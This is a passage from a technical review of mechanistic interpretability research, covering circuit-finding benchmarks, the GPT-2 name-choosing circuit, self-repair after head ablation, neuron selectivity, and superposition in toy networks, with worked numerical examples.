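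*InterpBench* (2024) describes a compromise, a set of 85 transformers trained like ordinary models but under constraints that made them follow the circuits of Tracr programs. An additional model, with six layers of four attention heads each, follows a simplified version of the circuit that researchers have proposed for how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John.

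For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on the name task and used it to compare ways of finding circuits. Each method scores the connections between parts by their importance. The researchers then calculated how often a connection in the true circuit scores higher than one outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

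The most direct method, exact patching, patches in a value from another prompt on one connection at a time. This is very slow when there are many connections. Attribution patching only estimates the effect of each patch, by multiplying the change in the signal by the slope, the rate at which the output responds to a small change:

effect ≈ (new signal − old signal) × slope

The estimate can be badly wrong if the slope isn't constant. For example, suppose a part outputs 0 for any signal up to 5, and the excess above 5 for larger signals. When the signal rises from 0 to 10, the output rises by 5. But the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points along the way. At signals of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6. Multiplying that by the change of 10 gives an estimate of 6,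 much closer to the true effect of 5.

For ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness:

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is how strongly the model's output favors the right answer over the one the other prompt calls for, and "nothing" means that every part takes its value from the other prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. The researchers calculated f for circuits of ten sizes and scored each method by the average distance of f from 1, so a lower score is better.

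| Method | Finding the true connections (1 is best) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
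| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Most of these methods did much better than chance at finding the true connections. Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit, which is surprising because its circuits for GPT-2 small were narrowly the most faithful. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several change together. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because attribution patching also treats connections separately. The result also comes from a single network.

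Faithfulness was also a poor guide to which other methods would find the true connections. Information flow routes only checks how similar the signals at the two ends of a connection are. It found the true connections just as well as integrated gradients over inputs did, though its circuits for GPT-2 small were far less faithful. The two columns describe different networks, which may account for some of the mismatch. The faithfulness test also favours methods that use values from the other prompt, because it uses those values when it replaces parts. Still, a high faithfulness score alone is weak evidence that a method has found the parts the model uses.

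### Looking for a variable instead of a circuit

The benchmark also tests methods that start with a proposed algorithm and look for where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If certain activity in a model represents the carry, copying it from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

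Mueller and colleagues used a method that learns which directions in activation space best match a given variable. In the best layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, interventions on the carry produced the predicted answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a variable that records the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The lower figure might mean that the method failed to locate the carry, or that Llama doesn't add by carrying. The researchers can't tell which because Llama's algorithm, unlike the built networks' circuits, is unknown.

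Newer methods have improved these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition using the benchmark, attributes some of the progress on circuits to combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable contributions. For variables, methods that can learn non-linear relationships did substantially better. But these more flexible methods are also more likely to find a match by coincidence, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate explanation.

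### Many explanations of one small network

The benchmarks assume there is one right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation of a trained network. They trained a network to compute XOR, a logic function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

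Eighty-five of the candidate circuits computed XOR without error when run with everything else removed. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent labellings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

One neuron can fit several labels because its activity is a continuous number, while a logic gate gives only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if everything above 0.3 counts as 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.7. The labels of later neurons must follow from those of earlier ones, which excludes some combinations of labels but leaves many.

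Starting from an algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. XOR has many equivalent formulas. For example, "A or B, but not both" combines an OR gate with an AND gate, while "A without B, or B without A" uses other intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth might implement. They tested only two of them with interchange interventions, and both passed perfectly in at least one place in the network, for a total of 159 places.

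Prinz and colleagues had found that many different crab circuits could produce the same rhythm, whereas here a single network with fixed weights has different explanations. The numbers depend partly on the researchers' counting rule, which treats two circuits as different even if one only adds an idle neuron to the other. Two separate circuits might also both be at work in the intact network, like two brain areas that can each perform a task alone. The explanations would then conflict only if each were taken to be the sole mechanism. Explanations that assign different gates to the same neuron are harder to reconcile.

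### What might narrow the choice

The problem grew with network size within the range that Méloux and colleagues could test. As they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted perfectly rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

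Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, so they examined only its last few small layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly there. This suggests that the problem is not confined to logic functions, though this network is still tiny compared with a language model. They accept that their results may not hold for language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

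When researchers trained a network of fixed size to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one function to four, then levelled off. A network that computes more functions probably has less spare capacity, so fewer subsets of it can compute any one function alone. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of working circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

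Preferring the simplest explanation would also exclude many candidates, but several equally simple ones remained in these experiments. In any case, it would be odd to reject a very different explanation only because it involves one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues find it more promising to require that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out. For example, removing a neuron that a proposed circuit excludes from the intact network should not affect the behaviour. Running the circuit alone cannot test this, because the neuron is already gone. They also recommend checking an explanation against several criteria instead of maximising one score.

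They allow that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control a network. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those two formulations give the same predictions in every case, while two explanations of a network may match on the inputs used to find them and differ elsewhere. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so two explanations of an XOR network have little room to differ about its normal behaviour. They are more likely to differ about what happens when someone alters a neuron that only one of them includes.

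## Removing attention heads from a language model

Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate circuit because their networks had only a few neurons. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, so researchers have to trace its behaviours step by step. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) does this for the narrow task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Many later experiments on removing heads use the same task.

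They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### A circuit for choosing a name

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out the repeated name and giving the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure. An attention head forms a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token. The better the two match, the more the head attends to that earlier token and the more of its value the head copies to the current position.

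| Class | Number of heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to find where "John" first occurred |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" directly to the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
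| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when an experimenter has removed the name movers |

The researchers found these heads by starting at the output and working backwards. They first ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as Anna, Paul and Kate. They then repeated the original run, but replaced one head's output with its output from the second sentence and held every other head at its original output. The change could therefore not reach the logits through other heads. They call this path patching. In ordinary activation patching, the change can also alter the outputs of later heads.

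Replacing any of three heads in this way greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and position, attend mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it makes an overconfident mistake.

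The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into their queries picked out the four S-inhibition heads, which send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. The researchers could reverse each signal separately by patching from sentences with other names or a different word order. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

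where each signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed. With both correct, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With only the position reversed, it gives −1.32, so the model should prefer "John", and it did (the measured value was −0.99). The same method then led back to the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

### What the faithfulness score measures

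To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its heads and mean-ablated all the other heads, leaving the MLP blocks alone. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87 percent of the model's performance.

That figure depends on the replacement values. The researchers averaged each head's output over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. This average carries no information about which name is repeated, but it can still indicate that a name should come next. Zero ablation would remove that indication too, so the circuit would also have to contain whatever makes the model produce a name at all. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) concludes that the two kinds of ablation test different tasks, and that scores are highly sensitive to small changes in method.

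The result also depends on whether researchers remove heads or connections. Suppose that in a proposed circuit, head A affects the output only through head B. If a researcher keeps both heads and ablates all the others, A can still affect the output directly, so the circuit's score can include the effect of a connection that isn't in the circuit. Ablating individual connections avoids this.

The score can also change depending on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average of 2.5 by the model's average of 3.5 gives a score of 71 percent. But if the researcher calculates a percentage for each sentence first, the scores are 50 and 200 percent, which average 125 percent.

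A circuit can thus be the best one only for a particular test. When a benchmark compares a circuit found by an automatic method with one that people found by hand, the two may differ simply because the searches used different ablations.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. To test this, they inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause in which John hands something over. The model then preferred the wrong answer, "John", 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without the insertion. Adding another "John" instead of another "Mary" caused almost no mistakes, so the mistakes weren't due simply to the extra sentence.

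The change was in the predicted direction, but the model still preferred "Mary" 77 percent of the time. The simple procedure would rule out both names and leave the model to guess, so something in these sentences must still favour the right answer. The circuit as described doesn't explain what. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

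### The backup heads

The three name movers are the heads that most strongly raise the logit of "Mary". When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

When the researchers repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that some heads that previously had little direct influence now had much more. One negative name mover, 10.7, had begun to raise the logit difference. They selected eight of the newly influential heads and named them backup name movers. In the undamaged model, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names, and the other two attended mainly to "John". The name "backup" therefore describes what these heads do after the removal.

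When experimenters silenced brain areas in rats and finches, the disturbance made unnecessary areas look essential. In the language model, the reaction of other parts has the opposite effect and makes the name movers look almost irrelevant.

This did not show up in the faithfulness score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did for most choices of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two 3.09 apart in logit difference, most of the full model's original 3.56. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

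### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two ways to measure a part's importance. The direct effect of removing a part is how much the output changes when every other part keeps its normal activity, while the total effect is how much it changes when later parts can change in response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between them:

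self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, a head may directly add 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing it should lower that logit by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, the self-repair is −0.3, because the later parts also work less well without the head.

McGrath and colleagues had expected such further damage to be common. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated the attention heads one layer at a time, replacing their activity with activity from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

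When an attention layer was removed, later layers partly made up for the loss in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was removed. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most probable token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70 percent of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named the increased contribution of later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

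Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found self-repair in many later heads of this and other models. The amount varied widely even for the same head. The rest of the model made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and for more than the head had contributed on others. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing them. An average over many sentences can therefore be a poor guide to what a head contributes to any one of them.

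### Repair by rescaling and by erasing less

Some self-repair doesn't require any other head or MLP block to respond. Before a model calculates its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides everything that remains by a smaller number, which makes it larger. When nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change is

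change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

where S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. So a 2 percent change in scale is enough to produce a self-repair of 0.19.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Rescaling's contribution also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, zero ablation shrank the stream on every token tested, while substituting activity from other text shrank it on about 91 percent.

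Self-repair can also occur because later parts of the model normally cancel some of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7, although no part has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

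Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair. When they removed one head from Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But different neurons did so on different prompts, and this variability made Rushing and Nanda doubt that the repair had a single explanation.

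### Does self-repair weaken in larger models?

More recent work separates these contributions. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to sentences like the one about Mary and John and removed the heads that retrieve the right name. They divide the result as follows:

loss at the output = direct contribution removed − weaker suppression − response of other parts − rescaling

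The suppression comes from heads like the negative name movers. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this, the other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and rescaling for the remaining 0.14 or so.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the damage so that each model lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model made up for the whole loss and ended slightly above its normal performance, while the largest still lost 0.38 logits. One reason is that the two suppression heads they tracked normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has less suppression to reduce.

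In a further experiment, they removed retrieval heads and stopped particular other heads from responding by fixing their outputs at their normal values.

| Logits | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss with all responses allowed | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backup heads fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and suppression heads fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

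The backup heads helped in both models, since holding them fixed made the loss larger. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it increased the loss by 0.30 logits, although the attention heads' combined direct response was only 0.07. The selected heads may be helping while others counteract them, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this.

They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can exaggerate damage and rescaling, but they found a similar overall trend when they instead stored the heads' weights at lower precision, as companies do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55 percent in the smallest model to 91 percent in the largest, though not steadily.

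The evidence so far does not show that self-repair generally fades as models grow. McGrath and colleagues found about 70 percent repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, though they removed whole layers and tested factual recall. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for induction heads. Removing the five main ones cut the models' gain from repeated text by 3.6 to 63.7 percent, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large.

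But a small loss doesn't necessarily mean that other heads changed what they were doing. They may already have been doing the same job, like two brain areas that can each perform a task alone. Rushing and Nanda had noted informally that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. Both observations could be correct if larger models have more induction heads at work. In Pythia-2.8B, the wider group that contained the five main heads made up 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing the whole group destroyed 97 percent of the gain. Removing the same number of heads from outside the group destroyed only 3 percent, so the number of heads removed doesn't explain the loss.

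### Backup function or by-product?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards a model for working when parts are missing. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, and say their results disprove the suggestion. The results show that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout might still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

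Spare parts are puzzling in a model trained without dropout. Nobody removes layers from a model in normal use, so parts that help only after a removal would waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks a part by accident, which would make spare parts useful, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Rushing and Nanda think at least some self-repair is a by-product. Ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and training doesn't select for sensible responses to such a state. Rescaling is the clearest example, since LayerNorm does the same division whether or not a head is missing.

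They also describe a possibility between these two, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a running guess, and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do the job also removes the signal that it needs doing. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it.

The backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with all heads in place. They also begin to copy names when an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. So the backup heads have a normal use, and removing the name movers creates a situation in which the backups are useful again.

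Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They think the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part already react to it in the intact model. To test this, they gradually varied the activity of an important part instead of removing it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict.

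The strength of these neurons' signal is λ. At λ = 1 they have their normal activity, and at λ = −1 they have the activity from a matching statement with the opposite answer. At λ = 0 they are halfway between and carry no information about the answer. The contribution of a later part to the right verdict is then approximately

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. For one neuron in the Mistral model, both are about −0.4, so it counts against the right verdict by 0.8 logits in the intact model, by 0.4 when the signal is neutral, and not at all when the signal is reversed. Altering the signal only reduces this negative contribution, but someone who compared only the intact and altered models might think the neuron had started to support the right verdict.

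Of 81 later parts, 68 depended reliably on the signal, and 52 of these had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts counterweights. They repeated the experiment on the name circuit in GPT-2 small by varying two name movers. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers fit the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the largest γ in magnitude, at −0.89. The largest for a backup head was −0.13.

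The backup heads respond to partial changes, which is good evidence that they don't stay inactive until the name movers fail completely. The result also makes it less likely that self-repair occurs only when a part has an unnatural value, since every value between λ = 1 and λ = −1 lies within the range of the two original runs. The combination is still artificial, because the altered part's value doesn't match the rest of the sentence.

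However, the results don't show that all self-repair is fading opposition, because a head that already supports the right name, and supports it more when the name movers weaken, also has a negative γ. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that some backup heads are like this, since the heads that became the main contributors after the removal had already helped slightly before it. The straight line is only an approximation. In the true-or-false experiments, a curve predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths slightly better.

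Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. The two figures measure different things, but the method probably also contributes to the gap, since replacing a part's activity with a value from another sentence does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

Self-repair seems to be mostly a result of parts performing their usual functions. A suppression head subtracts less when there is less to suppress, and a backup head may copy a name because no earlier head has done so. Neither need have developed to compensate for damage. A more direct test would be to find natural sentences in which the name movers respond weakly and check whether the backup heads contribute more.

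### Whether heads keep their roles

The induction heads got their name from a different task. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, they find the earlier "A B" and raise the logit of "B". In the name circuit they find the earlier occurrence in the same way, but the later heads use the result to locate the first "John". Describing induction heads as predicting the next word of a repeated phrase would be too narrow, because the same matching operation contributes differently to the behaviour in each task.

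If different behaviours share attention heads, it is hard to identify a separate role for each head by removing heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 sets of heads whose removal pushed language models towards target impairments. Sets for different targets shared many heads. The models typically answered 8.5 of 15 test items correctly before the removal and 4 after it. Restoring the most helpful single head among those tested raised the score only to 5.5, so the damage usually couldn't be attributed to one head.

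Roles can also change during training. Gupta and colleagues examined four Pythia models at several stages and found that suppression grew stronger and sometimes weakened again. Its strength tended to change with how far the middle layers overshot the final logit difference. Suppression may therefore develop to correct the overshoot, but they only observed the two changing together.

An account of what attention heads do in one model may not hold for another. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer, but some of them didn't attend to the names at all.

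The overall procedure may be more stable than the heads that carry it out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, as evidence that circuits' algorithms stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components change. If so, the claim that some heads copy the name that occurs once may be true of many models, even if the claim that head 9.9 does so is true of only one. But a looser description is easier to satisfy. "Finds the right name and outputs it" would fit almost any model that can do the task, and it would not have led anyone to predict that a second "Mary" causes mistakes.

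## Neurons that carry several features: superposition

An attention head has many thousands of weights, so it isn't surprising that one head can contribute to several behaviours. A single neuron seems more likely to have just one function. Neuroscientists often describe neurons by what makes them fire, and researchers have found some neurons in image-recognition networks that respond mainly to dog heads and others that respond mainly to bicycle wheels. If a neuron's function is to recognise dog heads, removing it should make the network worse at recognising dogs.

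### Selective neurons and what their removal damages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective neurons are also the ones a network needs most. They adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class of images that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. If a neuron averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1.

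Morcos and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from zeroing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less, though this was almost entirely due to the early layers. The researchers concluded that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, such as dogs, not features, such as floppy ears.

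In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of damage. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 kinds of places, so a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers it by 0.06 points.

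For more than half the neurons in the layer that contains the bed neuron, removing just that one neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since almost any disturbance will harm some class by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. This did less damage to the worst-affected class, so the individual neurons seem to be special in this network.

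The bed neuron responds to pictures of beds, which gave an independent reason to expect the damage its removal causes. This distinguishes it from the Donkey Kong transistors, although losing one of those can also damage only a few behaviours. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a neuron's responses which class would be damaged most by removing that neuron. The program was right 39 percent of the time in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing.

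The two studies are compatible because a neuron can matter a great deal for a few classes but very little on average. A neuron's selectivity predicts how much removing it damages accuracy on particular classes much better than it predicts the overall damage. Bedrooms depend on the bed neuron as well as youth hostels, and each class depends on several neurons, so it would be wrong to call it the youth hostel neuron. Removing the ten most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by just over 40 percentage points on average.

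*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some neurons matter for most classes, some for a few and some for none, and that different neurons can carry the same feature. The damage from removing a neuron also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues found that removing single neurons from a layer did much less damage to any class when they had trained the network with dropout in that layer.

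According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), removing neurons can show only what a trained network relies on, not whether a network must develop selective neurons to do well. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos avoided this limitation by penalising selectivity during training. In a follow-up study, they found that reducing selectivity made networks better at handling naturally corrupted images. The bed neuron may therefore be part of how one network recognises bedrooms, even if another network could recognise them without one.

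### Why a network would share its neurons

Many neurons, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists use the related term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study mainly from the AI company Anthropic, explains polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

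They demonstrated this in a network small enough to understand completely. It takes a list of n features, x, compresses them into m neurons, h, and tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the table W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far the neurons' activity points in each feature's direction. The network then adds a constant b for each feature, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the output and x, with more weight on the more important features.

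The researchers gave the network five features and two neurons. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

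Sharing a neuron works better when features are rare, as the case of two features and one neuron shows. The network could store one feature and ignore the other, or it could store both by using positive activity for one and negative activity for the other. If it stores both and only one is active, the other gets a negative reading, which ReLU turns into zero, so there is no error. The two features interfere only when both are active, which seldom happens if they are rare.

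Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and when active has a value anywhere between 0 and 1. With b at zero, ignoring one feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, and the average squared error is p/3. Storing the features as opposites causes an average squared error of p²/3, which is a tenth as much when p is 0.1. If the features are always active, both errors are 1/3. The network can then do better by storing one feature and using b to output the average of the other, which reduces the error to 1/12.

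Without the ReLU, the negative readings would count as errors, and it would never be worth storing more features than there are neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which features overlap but the network still leaves some out, from full representation, in which it stores them all.

A large network can fit far more features per neuron than these examples show, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may in effect be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. But they say it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

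### Removing a neuron from the toy network

Three features in two neurons are enough to show how superposition affects ablation experiments. Suppose the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, b is zero, and feature f1 lies along neuron 1.

| Feature | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| f3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The overlap between any two of these directions is −0.5. If only f1 is active, with a value of 1, the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If f1 and f2 are both active with a value of 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and f3 has a reading of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output still shows the right two features, but at half their strength.

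The next table gives the output for f1, f2 and f3 when only one of them is active.

| Active feature | Intact network | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| f3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Neuron 1 supplies a quarter of the reading for each feature other than f1, but an experimenter might call it the f1 neuron because removing it erases f1. Removing neuron 2 leaves f1 intact but makes f2 and f3 indistinguishable. The network therefore needs neuron 2 to tell f2 from f3, although neuron 2 doesn't represent either of them.

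These roles also depend on how the three directions line up with the neurons, which is arbitrary. If we turn all three directions by 45 degrees, their overlaps stay the same, so the intact network gives the same output for every input. But removing neuron 1 now halves f1 instead of erasing it. Removing the same neuron can therefore have different effects in two networks that behave identically when intact.

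We can turn the directions without changing what this network computes because it applies ReLU only to its output. In many real layers, each neuron has its own ReLU or a similar function, so turning the directions would change the computation. Elhage and colleagues think this makes features more likely, though not certain, to line up with neurons. This alignment could explain why neurons mattered more than random directions in the network that Zhou and colleagues studied.

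In the toy network, the features, rather than the neurons, have definite functions. Setting the f1 column of W to zero removes f1, but f2 and f3 still work perfectly when either occurs alone. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes a method for splitting a network's weights into parts, therefore treats each column as a separate mechanism.

Even so, removing a feature can have side effects. When f1 and f2 are active together, deleting the f1 column raises the output for f2 from 0.5 to 1. An experimenter who tested only this case might conclude that the function of f1 is to suppress f2. Erasing the f1 direction from the neurons' activity, instead of deleting the column, has a different side effect. The f1 direction here is neuron 1, so erasing it also cuts the outputs for f2 and f3 to 0.75.

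### Searching for the features

The features of the toy network are known because the researchers supplied them. In a language model, researchers have to find them, and a popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it as a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity x in two steps:

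f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

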